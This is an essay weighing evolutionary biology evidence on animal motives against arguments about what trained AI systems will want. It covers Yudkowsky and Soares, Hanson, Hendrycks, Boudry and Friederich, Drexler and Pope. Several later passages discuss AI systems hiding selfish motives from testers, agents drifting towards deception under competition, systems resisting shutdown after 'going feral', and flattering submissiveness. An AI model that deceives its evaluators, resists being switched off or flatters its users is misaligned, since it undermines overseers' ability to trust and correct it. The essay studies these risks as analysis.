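Dopamine can also override other motives in similar ways in insects and mammals. In *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences* (2023), Jovanoski, Duquenoy and colleagues activated certain dopamine neurons in fruit flies while the flies smelled an odour. When hungry, the flies later neglected food and endured electric shocks to reach that odour. Rats that can stimulate their own reward pathways with a lever will also neglect food and cross an electrified floor.

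Inheritance may not explain all of the resemblance. Many dopamine neurons in flies signal punishment, and two lineages could have separately come to use the same chemical in similar ways. *A common modular design of nervous systems originating in soft-bodied invertebrates* compares vertebrates with a predatory sea slug. In the slug, the network that controls feeding also controls whether the animal approaches or avoids something. Vertebrates divide these functions between the basal ganglia and the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger. The paper leaves open how much of the similarity comes from shared ancestry and how much from convergence. Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Cephalopod Brains*, find the same question unresolved for the brains of octopuses and their relatives, even though biologists often present these brains as a standard case of convergence with vertebrates.

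The basic motives to eat and avoid injury are therefore weaker evidence of convergence than the number of species that have them would suggest. A more distant comparison is the bacterium *E. coli*, which has no nerves but swims towards sugars and amino acids and away from some harmful chemicals. Few people would call that a motive, but it shows that very different machinery can produce the same two tendencies.

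Defence of resources is better evidence, because it occurs in scattered species, many of which have close relatives that don't do it. Some limpets guard patches of algae, some damselfish guard gardens of seaweed, and many nectar-feeding birds guard flowers. It also depends on whether the resource is worth the effort. Frank Gill and Larry Wolf worked this out for golden-winged sunbirds in Kenya in 1975. A sunbird needs about four hours of feeding a day when each flower holds 2 microlitres of nectar, but only 2.7 hours when each holds 3. Feeding uses about 1,000 calories an hour, sitting uses 400, and chasing intruders uses 3,000. (These are small calories, a thousandth of those on food labels.) The birds spent about 0.28 hours a day on chases. If guarding the flowers raises the nectar in each from 2 microlitres to 3, then

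energy saved = 1.33 × (1,000 − 400) ≈ 800 calories

energy spent = 0.28 × (3,000 − 400) ≈ 730 calories

and defence just pays. If the flowers are richer, and guarding them raises the nectar from 4 microlitres to 6, the bird saves only about 400 calories and would do better to let others feed. Someone who predicted that animals will defend resources would often be wrong, but someone who compared the costs and benefits would do much better.

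### Animals that give up their lives

Exceptions to self-preservation seem more damaging to the idea of universal motives. Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and soon die. Male antechinuses, small insect-eating marsupials in Australia, mate intensively for one to three weeks and then all die because high levels of stress hormones make their immune systems fail.

Neither animal seeks death. A salmon on its way to spawn still flees from a bear. It dies because of a change in its body that comes with breeding. In 1961, O. H. Robertson reported that kokanee salmon he had castrated when young could live for eight years, about twice as long as usual.

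After laying eggs, a female octopus guards them, largely stops eating, and dies at about the time they hatch. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, which produce hormones, from brooding octopuses. The octopuses abandoned their eggs, started eating again and lived much longer. Hunger, one of the most widespread motives among animals, can therefore disappear when an animal no longer needs to eat to reproduce.

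Biologists explain such cases by asking how many offspring an animal could still expect to have. Suppose an act adds *G* offspring but brings a probability *m* of dying, and survival would be worth another *V* offspring on average. Selection favours the act if

*G* > *mV*

An animal with no prospect of breeding again has a *V* of nearly zero, so selection can favour even certain death in return for a small gain.

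Male redback spiders in Australia come close to this. While mating, the male somersaults onto the female's fangs, and she often eats him. In 1996 Maydianne Andrade reported that males who were eaten mated for about 25 minutes, compared with 11 for those who survived, and fertilised more eggs. Females that had eaten their first mate were also more likely to reject the next male. Andrade later found that more than 80% of males die without finding a female. If a survivor has a 20% chance of finding a second mate as good as the first, surviving increases his expected offspring by 20%. Being eaten then leaves him with more offspring on average if it increases his offspring from the first mating by more than 20%.

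Workers that die for their colony need a further explanation, because most of them never breed. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves its barbed sting in the skin and dies of the injury. Its genes can still spread through the relatives it protects. According to W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours a sacrifice when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the animal gives up, *b* is the number its relatives gain, and *r* is how closely related they are. A sterile worker gives up no offspring of its own, so the main loss from its death is the help it could have given the colony later.

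These explanations predict which individuals should take the greatest risks. Without such predictions they would be circular, because biologists would just be assuming that every sacrifice somehow helps reproduction. In one South American termite, workers carry toxic blue crystals on their backs and burst when enemies attack. In 2012 Jan Šobotník and colleagues found that older workers, whose worn jaws make them less useful for gathering food, carry more of the crystals and burst more readily. Male mantises, unlike male redbacks, often have a good chance of mating again, so they should try to avoid being eaten. In 2006 Jonathan Lelito and William Brown reported that males approach hungry females more cautiously than well-fed ones.

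The exceptions show that evolution does not always produce animals that put their own survival first. They support the narrower claim that selection favours self-protection to the extent that survival helps to spread an animal's genes. Natural selection therefore favours survival as a means of spreading genes, but the animal itself may not pursue survival as a means to anything. A rabbit may have no concept of death, but it fears foxes, and this fear probably works much like a final goal. Animals on islands without predators often lose much of their fear, and then do little to protect themselves when cats or people arrive.

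### What animals want in a mate

Mate preferences are probably the hardest motives to predict. Peahens are attracted to trains covered in eyespots, and female satin bowerbirds to twig structures that males decorate with blue objects. The main explanations for such preferences can all apply to the same species.

According to the sensory bias hypothesis, a preference can start as a side effect of senses that evolved for another purpose. Female guppies tend to prefer males with large, bright orange spots. In 2002 Helen Rodd and colleagues showed guppies objects of various colours and found that both sexes responded most to orange, perhaps because guppies eat orange fruit that falls into their streams. Across populations, attraction to orange objects explained 94% of the variation in how strongly females preferred orange males. Someone who knew how guppies find food could therefore have made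 a good guess about which mates they prefer.

Ronald Fisher described a process that makes preferences look much more arbitrary. Suppose some females happen to prefer long tails. Their offspring tend to inherit genes for both the preference and the tail. Long-tailed males then get more mates, so genes for long tails spread, and genes for the preference spread with them. This makes a long tail even more of an advantage, and the process can run away until the tail does too much harm to survival. In Russell Lande's 1981 model, average tail length *t* and the average length that females prefer, *p*, change together:

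Δ*p* = (*B*/*G*) Δ*t*

*G* is the genetic variation in tail length, and *B* measures how strongly genes for the preference are associated with genes for the tail. If *B*/*G* is 0.5, every extra centimetre of tail raises the preferred length by half a centimetre. The model has many possible resting points, with different tails and preferences, so chance can lead similar populations to very different results. But it assumes that being choosy doesn't reduce females' survival or reproduction. In later models, even a small reduction can remove most of these resting points, unless something else maintains the preference.

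Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo tested part of Fisher's idea on stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. In each generation, Wilkinson selected the 10 males out of 50 with the widest-set eyes for their body size, or in other lines the 10 with the narrowest. He mated them with 25 females picked at random. After 13 generations, females from the wide and unselected lines preferred males with wide-set eyes, but females from the narrow lines preferred males with narrow-set eyes. The females' preferences had changed even though Wilkinson selected only on the males' eyes. This shows that a preference can change along with an ornament, as Fisher's process requires, but not that this process produced the eye stalks in nature.

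Others think that ornaments are useful signals of quality. Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that a large ornament can be reliable because it is a handicap that a weak male could not bear. Marion Petrie tested whether peacocks' trains indicate anything useful. She put eight males in separate pens, each with four randomly assigned peahens, and raised the chicks under the same conditions. In 1994 she reported that chicks whose fathers had larger eyespots weighed more at 84 days and were more likely to be alive two years after their release into a park. A peahen that chose such a male might therefore have healthier young. But eight fathers is a small sample, and the peahens could see their mates and may have put more resources into eggs fathered by attractive ones.

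Even the peahen's preference for elaborate trains is in dispute. Mariko Takahashi and colleagues watched peafowl in Japan for seven years and reported in 2008 that females did not favour males with more elaborate trains. Stalk-eyed flies are not a clear example of Fisher's process either, because other researchers have found that a male's eye span reflects how well he fed as a larva and how well his genes let him cope with poor food. An ornament could begin with a sensory bias, grow through Fisher's process and still carry information about health.

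Biologists can often predict which sex will be choosier about mates, but not what it will choose. Robert Trivers argued in 1972 that the sex that invests more in each offspring should be choosier, and that the other sex should compete for mates. In most animals, females invest more. But in jacanas, a group of water birds, males incubate the eggs and females fight over males, as his theory predicts.

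### The argument from ice cream

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use evolved tastes to argue that developers cannot expect a trained AI system to want what they trained it for. They imagine an intelligent alien watching early humans. If it knew only that humans needed chemical energy, it might predict that their descendants would love jet fuel. After studying human taste buds, it might predict raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, which has more fat, sugar and salt than ice cream and is closer to ancestral food. Instead, supermarkets sell ice cream, and people like it less once it melts, although melting doesn't make it less nutritious. Sucralose would be even harder to predict, because people seek it out for its sweetness although it provides almost no energy.

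Yudkowsky and Soares argue that selection favoured animals that ate energy-rich food, and happened to produce taste buds that led them to such food in the environment of the time. Many other taste buds would have done the same. Technology then gave humans foods that had never existed, and their tastes led them to choose some that no longer served the original purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares think that rerunning this process with slightly different apes might produce "a radically different result". They give the peacock's tail as an example of an even stranger link between selection and outcome, since sexual selection can stabilise almost any trait.

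They apply this to an imaginary chatbot, Mink, whose makers train it to delight its users. If it came to want exactly that and gained power, it might keep people drugged in cages, where they would be easy to delight. If its wants had drifted as far from that goal as human sexual desire has from having children, it might prefer artificial conversation partners. The book's claim is that the real preferences would be too complicated for anyone to predict, so these scenarios are not forecasts. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared this with fast food, where new technology turned a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them into a large one.

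*A lot of people want kids*, a page on the book's website, answers the objection that many people do want children by arguing that very few try to have as many as possible. Sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, whereas people who cared only about spreading their genes would pay the banks.

*I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes*, a LessWrong post, describes a tasting inspired by the book, which helps test whether ice cream was really so hard to predict. According to the full results in the comments, six people scored both foods, and each food averaged 8.5. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both a 10. The volunteers were few and probably curious, so their scores can't show what most people would like, but the alien's guess was at least not absurd.

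The book's example also concerned what shops sell, which depends on more than taste. One commenter argued that cream and plant sugar were predictable because farmers can produce them cheaply, while nobody can farm bears, and that people digest cream more easily than pure fat. Another replied that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact. The first commenter conceded that the freezing was harder to foresee. A fair test would require predictions about a food or habit whose popularity the forecaster did not already know.

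Sweet taste evolved again in some birds, which is something like the imagined rerun. Mammals taste sugar with a receptor made of two proteins. Cats lack a working gene for one of them and are indifferent to sugar. In 2012 Peihua Jiang and colleagues reported that the same gene was broken in seven of 12 other species in the order Carnivora. Birds lost the gene early in their history, yet hummingbirds, which live on nectar, strongly prefer sugar. Maude Baldwin and colleagues showed in 2014 that the hummingbirds' savoury receptor had changed so that it responds to sugar. The same receptor changed separately in songbirds, through different mutations.

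These cases suggest that an observer who knew an animal's diet could usually predict whether it likes sugar. They count against the idea that reruns of evolution would produce radically different tastes, at least when tastes are described this broadly. But they support what Yudkowsky and Soares say about artificial sweeteners. Aspartame tastes sweet to people but apparently not to mice, and hummingbirds show no liking for it. Whether a sugar substitute tastes sweet to an animal depends on details of its receptor that an observer couldn't infer from its diet.

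Falk Lieder made a more general case for predictability in January 2026, in the comments on a repost of Robin Hanson's essay about the book. He argued that any limited agent needs ways to detect that it has achieved an important subgoal. These detectors check only a few features, chosen because they mattered in past conditions, so new things that share those features will set them off. He thought developers could use this to predict many failures in trained systems. Erich Grunewald replied that the theory works for ice cream and contraception but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasticism. The theory might predict that detectors will misfire, but not how. Aspartame fits both views, because one could predict that some false sweetener exists for most animals that like sugar, but not which sweetener.

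### Does the argument prove too much?

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies* (September 2025), the economist Hanson summarises the book as claiming that selection or training reveals little about what a mind will want in new conditions, that powerful AI systems will therefore want things we cannot predict, and that most such wants would lead them to kill us. He objects that the same reasoning applies to our own descendants, whom selection and culture will also change and who may be far more powerful than anyone who has not changed. If the argument is sound, we should expect them to kill whoever is weaker and to have lost everything we value. Hanson finds this conclusion implausible, so he thinks the argument must be too strong.

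Hanson considers two reasons for treating AI differently from humans. The first is that AI may change faster, but he expects culture to change human values quickly too, and he doubts that clock time is what matters. The second is that human desires are less pliable than those of AI systems, but he thinks culture makes humans quite pliable. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds and that past selection or training predicts nothing. He doubts, too, that people must exert all their influence on AI early, since they might go on rewarding or discouraging its behaviour for a long time.

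A commenter on Hanson's post replied with an analogy to engines. Most random changes to a blueprint would ruin an engine, but skilled engineers can make changes that don't, and people who value joy can likewise choose to create successors who value it. This answers Hanson only if people have better control over how their descendants' values change than developers have over AI, which is one of the things Hanson disputes.

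A better reply to Hanson's challenge is that our descendants share our ancestry. They will inherit hunger, fear and attachment to their children unless something removes these traits, and closely related lineages tend to evolve in similar ways. The book's argument can therefore apply strongly to a mind built differently from ours and only weakly to our grandchildren. This reply weakens over time. Hanson's challenge is serious for descendants as distant from us as we are from the first mammals, and anyone who accepts the argument about AI should worry about them too.

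The evidence on feeding and injury supports Hanson's doubt about prediction well, but his summary is a little stronger than the book, in which Yudkowsky and Soares's alien correctly predicts that humans will seek energy-rich food. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, another page on the book's website, calls it an "easy call" that an AI system with many strange goals would want to build a lot of infrastructure, and a "hard call" what its exact preferences would be. Whether people could keep correcting those preferences depends on how training differs from evolution. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* points out that evolution could not select against eating ice cream because there was none in the environment where humans evolved.

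### Needs and tastes

Evidence from animals does not support a clean division between predictable instrumental goals and unpredictable final ones. Eating is a final goal for most animals, or close to one, and hunger is among the easiest motives to predict. Defending territory and staying alive are instrumental from the standpoint of selection, but whether an animal defends a territory can depend on how much nectar the flowers hold, and whether it tries to stay alive can depend on how likely it is to find another mate.

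A motive's predictability seems to depend more on how many other motives would have worked equally well. An animal that lives on nectar has to find sugar, and a liking for something else would not keep it alive. Peahens could probably have done about as well with a taste for some other ornament, especially if Fisher's process was important, since in that process a son's success depends on what other females like. Most motives are a mixture, in which need determines the broad target and history determines the details, as it did with the hummingbird's receptor.

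If AI systems acquire motives in a similar way, one might predict roughly what they want from what their training rewarded, but miss details that become important when they have new options. That would support Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that training a system to be pleasant doesn't guarantee that it will want people to flourish. It would not support their stronger claim that its preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", which also relies on the premise that most things a mind could prefer do not involve happy, healthy people. The premise is plausible as a claim about all possible preferences, but selection does not draw preferences at random, and even sucralose appeals to people because it activates the receptor that responds to sugar.

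## Is training an AI system enough like natural selection for the comparison to hold?

Both training and natural selection build complicated behaviour by keeping whatever scores well. But an organism's traits last only if it survives and reproduces, and a system in training faces no similar condition. The comparison fits better for competition among AI systems, where developers copy successful systems and abandon unsuccessful ones. The best-known argument that AI will evolve selfish behaviour is about this competition, and it can fail even if training and evolution have a lot in common.

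### Two ways of following a slope

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. Developers usually train a network by gradient descent. A program measures the network's errors on some examples, calculates how this measure (the loss) would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it:

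new θ = old θ − η∇*L*

Here θ is the list of parameters, *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is the list of slopes, and η sets the size of the step.

Natural selection can also follow a slope. In a model that Russell Lande published in 1979, a population's average traits *z* change in each generation by

Δ*z* = *G*∇ln *w*

where *w* is average fitness and *G* is the heritable variation in the traits. If every animal in a population has the same genes for leg length, selection cannot make the legs longer, however much that would help. Gradient descent does not have to wait for variation, because the program can calculate the effect of changing a parameter without building a second network and testing it. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, adds that even a badly performing network provides information about how to improve it, whereas an organism that dies young affects the next generation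 only by being absent from it.

Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection. The system tries various actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Like selection, training cannot favour a behaviour that has never occurred.

Competition among developers differs from both processes.

| | Natural selection | A training run | Competition among developers |
|---|---|---|---|
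| What varies | Organisms in a population | One network's parameters, over time | Finished systems, designs, data and training methods |
| What lasts | Genes that leave more copies | Parameter values that improve the score | Whatever people buy, use and build on |
| Where improvements come from | Random mutation and recombination | Calculated slopes, or rewarded trials | Deliberate design, with much trial and error |
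| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | The developers | Customers, developers, investors and regulators |
| Copying between lineages | Rare in animals, common in bacteria | Possible, if one system learns from another's outputs | Constant |

For predicting an AI system's goals, the most important difference between training and natural selection is that developers choose what training rewards. Natural selection favors whatever helps organisms leave descendants, and staying alive nearly always helps. Developers can reward anything they can measure, including a system's willingness to let people switch it off.

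### Competition and selfish systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that developers will have less control over this criterion than they expect. Natural selection needs only three conditions, formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI will easily meet all three. There will be many systems with different abilities and goals. Developers base new systems on old ones, reusing designs and data even when they train a network from scratch. People will copy the systems that work best.

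His second premise is that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps an individual spread, often at the expense of others. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by others, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A male that cared for all cubs equally would leave fewer of its own.

Hendrycks expects something similar in business. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and a rival tells its system only to avoid getting caught. The second system can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when nobody would notice. It will tend to make more money, so other companies will have to copy it or lose business. They will also face pressure to remove human checks that slow their systems down. One careful developer could not prevent this, because less careful ones would take customers from it.

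This is a version of the argument that more options are better, which holds only if the extra options have no drawbacks. Customers may refuse to buy a system that might commit fraud on their behalf, and courts may hold the customers responsible if it does.

Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also very broad. It does not require selfish intent, and he says a system that takes over a person's job is often selfish. A combine harvester would meet that standard. Competition could easily favour systems that are selfish in this sense without producing any that resist human control, and his warning about catastrophe depends on systems that resist control.

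He is more convincing when he suggests that AI systems might converge on being useful to their users, but also on only appearing useful, since either could persuade people to adopt them. Customers who cannot tell the difference will adopt both kinds of system.

### Wolves and dogs

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. To predict whether selection will produce selfish animals, we therefore need to know who controls reproduction as well as whether the three conditions are met.

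Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that both count as selection, but argue that the distinction is crucial to which traits evolve. They consider today's AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and replace. Unlike an organism, GPT-4 did not produce its successor, GPT-5, by making slightly altered copies of itself.

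They also use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian. In the most clearly Darwinian populations, individuals inherit small random changes from a few parents, and lineages stay separate. AI developers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes and copy ideas from competitors.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) helps show how much copying matters. In its Darwinian model, two lineages never change their behaviour, so the population adapts only as one lineage's share grows. If a better lineage starts with 1% of the population and grows 10% faster than the other each generation, it needs about 48 generations to reach half. A company could copy a competitor's better method into the next version of its product.

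Boudry and Friederich think copying traits between lineages weakens natural selection's influence on AI, but it does not make the resulting AI any safer. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance between lineages, so a trait that harms people can spread faster than it would through inheritance alone.

### What breeders can see

Domestication does not guarantee safety either, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Breeders also cannot select for traits they don't notice. Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, wrote that people can act "only on external and visible characters", while nature can act on every internal organ. Similarly, developers who test a system's answers may end up with one that gives good answers during tests but not necessarily elsewhere.

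A selfish system that understood how people were judging it might hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich accept this but say the argument risks being circular, because it starts from a system that is already somewhat selfish, and natural selection was supposed to explain that selfishness. For deception to evolve gradually, many generations of systems would each have to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and selecting against it.

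This is a good objection to Hendrycks's explanation of how selfishness would arise, but a system could acquire an unwanted goal in some other way, as the agent that learned to collect keys did, and could then hide it. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave instrumental convergence out of their paper, so they do not claim to have ruled out this possibility.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people as imperfect breeders of AI systems, who can restore systems after failures or give extra resources to those whose behaviour they like. Selection can then favour a mixture of behaviour that benefits people and behaviour that serves the system itself, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. But if people direct their help too inaccurately, selection favours no alignment, even when the systems cannot restore themselves.

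A much simpler calculation than the paper's shows why accuracy matters. Suppose human help adds *b* to a system's growth, and acting in people's interests costs the system *c*. If people help an aligned system with probability *a*, and mistakenly help a self-serving one with probability 1 − *a*, the aligned system grows faster only if

*ab* − *c* > (1 − *a*)*b*, or *a* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*b*)

If the burden of alignment is a fifth of the value of the help, people have to be right more than 60% of the time. They have to be more accurate if the burden is larger.

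### Markets and runaway systems

Hendrycks could answer that a market is not a single breeder with a plan. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer under competition. Airlines lose passengers if their planes crash, and Pan Am went bankrupt after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures and led to costly settlements. Nuclear power now causes few deaths per unit of energy, although early critics had predicted that competition would make it less safe.

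As Boudry and Friederich discuss, regulators know the main ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in many more. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for centuries without understanding genes. Some of the breeders' experiments went wrong, as when potato breeders produced poisonous varieties, but breeding was still not the kind of blind selection that favours selfishness.

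Aviation and nuclear power show that competition does not always make technology more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence about harms that customers cannot see or do not suffer. Passengers have a strong interest in avoiding crashes, but a company whose AI system cheats its competitors may be satisfied with it. Cheating would put the company at a competitive disadvantage only if laws or lawsuits made it expensive.

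If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to evolve a drive to preserve themselves and to resist being switched off. Both sides agree on this. Boudry and Friederich call such a loss of human control over reproduction "going feral", after domestic animals that return to the wild.

Two small-scale experiments have examined the effects of competition on language-model agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), new agents replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents could not plan against each other, yet the population developed undesirable traits that the researchers had not directly rewarded. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports tests of six language-model agents in 50 competitive scenarios. Agents free to revise their strategies drifted towards deception, even where honest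 strategies could still work, apparently because deceptive strategies transferred better between tasks.

Hendrycks and his critics agree that competition can produce bad behaviour nobody asked for, and these results support that claim. They do not settle the dispute about real markets, because the researchers made survival depend on competitive success. A more realistic test would add customers who complain, regulators who investigate, and developers who withdraw bad products.

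AI systems that design their successors would be somewhere between domestic and feral. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will control reproduction at first by deciding which systems get computing power. But the traits of later systems would also depend on which earlier ones were best at designing and spreading their descendants. Boudry and Friederich think such systems would direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. The outcome would then depend on the designing systems' goals, so this would be reassuring only if those goals were already good.

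### Does anything in training favour survival?

Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what developers select. They keep parameters that lower the loss, designs that learn efficiently, and training procedures that reliably give useful results. They do not select for an individual system's survival. Many products also combine several models that start up for one task and then stop, so it may be unclear what a drive to survive would preserve.

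Some systems carry what they learn from one task to the next, but Drexler argues that knowledge can last without a lasting individual. For example, many copies of a system can share updates based on their combined experience, and no copy needs a goal of continuing to exist. Similarly, training a system to win a game does not train it to try to play often.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry makes the stronger claim that language models want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. The key-collecting agent is a counterexample, at least if "want" means what a system steers towards, because nobody programmed it to prefer keys to chests.

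Drexler accepts that a system could come to protect itself, for example through reinforcement learning, economic pressure, or imitation of the people who wrote its training data. Human writing is full of characters who fear death and seek power, and a language model can reproduce their behaviour. He regards these as risks of particular designs, which developers can change, rather than drives that any intelligent system must have.

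That distinction is useful, but the exceptions cover much of modern AI development. Most leading language models learn from human writing, and developers then use reinforcement learning to make them better at long tasks. A system that must keep running to finish a task may learn to avoid interruptions, even if nobody rewards survival itself. Drexler gives a good reason not to assume that AI systems have an animal's instinct for survival, but he does not show that they will lack self-protective behaviour.

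He also points out that Bostrom's thesis applies only to systems that pursue final goals, and that people often forget this condition. A system that answers a question and stops may be able to explain why survival is useful without doing anything to survive. Whether developers will keep building such systems depends partly on demand, since customers may pay more for systems that work towards a goal for weeks.

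If training favours whatever pleases people, the most likely fault is an excessive desire to please, or behaviour that looks like one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* agrees with Boudry and Friederich that developers select AI systems for usefulness, and expects these systems to become submissive and flattering. It warns that they could confirm people in unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. Drexler likewise compares the danger to social media that hold users' attention at the expense of their judgement. Neither harm requires a system to seek power, though a system that flatters its users could also do so.

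### Pope's objection to the human example

People also use human evolution to predict how quickly AI will improve. Human abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards, and some writers expect AI to make a similar jump, the "sharp left turn", after which methods for controlling it would fail. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the human jump had a special cause that AI development lacks.

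In his account, animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Only genetic changes pass to the next generation. Human culture removed this bottleneck. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserved only a ten-thousandth of what people learned, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection.

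To waste learning in this way, AI developers would have to run billions of steps of learning inside each system, delete the result, make one small change to the design, and start again. In practice they spend most of their computing power on a few large training runs, so Pope sees no comparable waste that a new process could end. He argues that predictions based on evolution wrongly generalize from a flaw peculiar to one process.

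Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly, for instance by contributing to AI research. But he expects a less abrupt change than humans went through, and thinks researchers could study its early stages in existing systems.

The best answer to Pope is that nobody knows why human abilities grew so quickly. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, often to young that imitate their parents. If this was happening long before human culture, the loss of learning at death may not have been the main obstacle to faster growth. Perhaps the important change was that ideas began to vary, spread and compete, which started a second, faster kind of evolution. A similar process might begin among AI systems no matter how efficiently developers use their computers.

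Imitation carries much less information than language, as a defender of Pope can reply. But Pope's argument requires us to understand the cause of the human jump well enough to know that it is absent from AI, and we are still uncertain about that cause. The critic therefore does not have to prove the alternative explanation.

Human technological culture is also a single case, so we cannot use it to estimate how often such jumps occur. Pope is right that it provides little support for confidently forecasting another jump. But he goes too far in concluding that there is therefore no reason to refer to evolution at all when forecasting the speed of AI development. A comparison with evolution can suggest a possibility to investigate even when we cannot use it to usefully estimate how likely that possibility is.

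In a related argument, Pope denies that people's failure to maximise their number of descendants is evidence that AI systems will fail to share our values. Experiments on trained systems are better evidence on this question, because we can interpret them without deciding how closely training resembles evolution.

### Looking for pressures that act on both

In 2023 Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar proposed a more selective use of biology. They imagined alien scientists who knew nothing about our physics but had models of many animals and some of their evolutionary history. By comparing sharks with dolphins, the aliens could probably learn something about how water behaves. Kulveit and Hadshar think we are in a similar position with AI, because we know little about the general laws of intelligence. Features that evolved repeatedly might reveal pressures that also act on AI systems.

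Their suggestions include agency, intelligence and the joining of cells into larger organisms. The last of these might show when separate agents combine into one. They acknowledge that AI is very different from biology, but point out that evolution has also produced ways of processing information and controlling behaviour. They would be more confident in a pattern that also appeared in human culture and technology.

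The comparison is most promising where the pressure comes from the task. Water resists a submarine as it resists a shark, so some of the same limits apply to engineering and evolution. The comparison is less promising for traits such as self-protection, which animals need in order to reproduce. To use a case of convergence as evidence about AI, one has to identify the pressure that produced it and show that training or the market applies the same pressure.

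### Trees and vascular tissue

A related essay from the same research group discusses what convergence depends on. Its main example is trees, which evolved many times but only among plants with vascular tissue. That tissue seems to have evolved only once, more than 420 million years ago. The essay suggests that dangerous features of AI may likewise be very likely to appear once some enabling feature exists, and much less likely without it.

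Imagine trying to keep the ancient world free of trees. One could look for tall woody plants and destroy them, but a single missed species could spread. Suppose 100 vascular lineages each have a 5% chance of evolving into trees, and inspectors catch 95% of those that do. The chance that at least one escapes is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

With 1,000 lineages it is about 92%. Preventing vascular tissue from spreading in the first place would be much more reliable.

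The essay applies this to situational awareness, a system's ability to recognise whether it is in training or in use and to reason about itself. It tentatively suggests that this ability depends on the system learning from the results of its own actions. If so, developers could prevent situational awareness by removing that feedback, which might work better than testing every system for it afterwards.

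Removing an enabling feature has a serious drawback if the feature is useful. Preventing trees by removing vascular plants, for example, would also eliminate wheat. Feedback from their own actions helps AI agents learn to carry out long tasks, so developers would be reluctant to give it up.

It is also hard to establish that a feature is necessary. Vascular tissue evolved only once, so we cannot observe many separate worlds without it. *Prototaxites*, an ancient organism that palaeontologists have often classified as a giant fungus, grew up to 8 metres tall without being a vascular plant. Plants might eventually have evolved another way to grow tall. Similarly, a language model can learn about language models and how people test them from published text, so it might become aware of its situation even without feedback from its actions.

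The answer also depends on the definition. If a tree must have growth rings, tree ferns do not count, and the features that make trees possible include some that evolved after vascular tissue. If any tall organism that lives on light counts, vascular tissue may not be necessary. Developers would likewise have to specify which kind of situational awareness is dangerous before they could find out what it requires.

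### Fourteen repeated inventions

AI designs may also converge. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, lists 14 design features that research groups invented three to five times. Spiro counts five inventions each for attention, which lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range.

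Spiro counts inventions as independent if different groups made them for different kinds of task. Under a stricter rule that also excludes shared authors, attention and normalisation still have four origins each. But researchers can learn from each other without writing a paper together. Layer normalisation became common in language models, but the 2016 paper that introduced it presents it as a modification of batch normalisation, which other researchers had introduced for image recognition the year before.

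Spiro acknowledges this problem and calls his counts upper bounds. Suppose a feature has five recorded inventions, and each of the last four had a 70% chance of being borrowed from earlier work. The expected number of independent origins is then 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. Citations and dates could help distinguish borrowing from independent invention, but researchers may pick up an idea at a conference and forget where they heard it.

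Even groups that had never read each other's work would learn from similar textbooks, use similar computer chips, and try to improve scores on the same tests. If they converged on a design, it might be because it suited those chips, and groups with different hardware might have chosen another. Such convergence would be conditional, like that of the fast-swimming vertebrates.

Spiro's list also includes only features invented at least three times, so it does not show how many useful features only one group invented. He estimates that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times as intense in AI as in biology, but he gets this figure by treating about 20 research groups as the counterpart of millions of species. A research group can work on many designs at once and borrow from all the other groups, so the number of groups is not comparable to the number of species.

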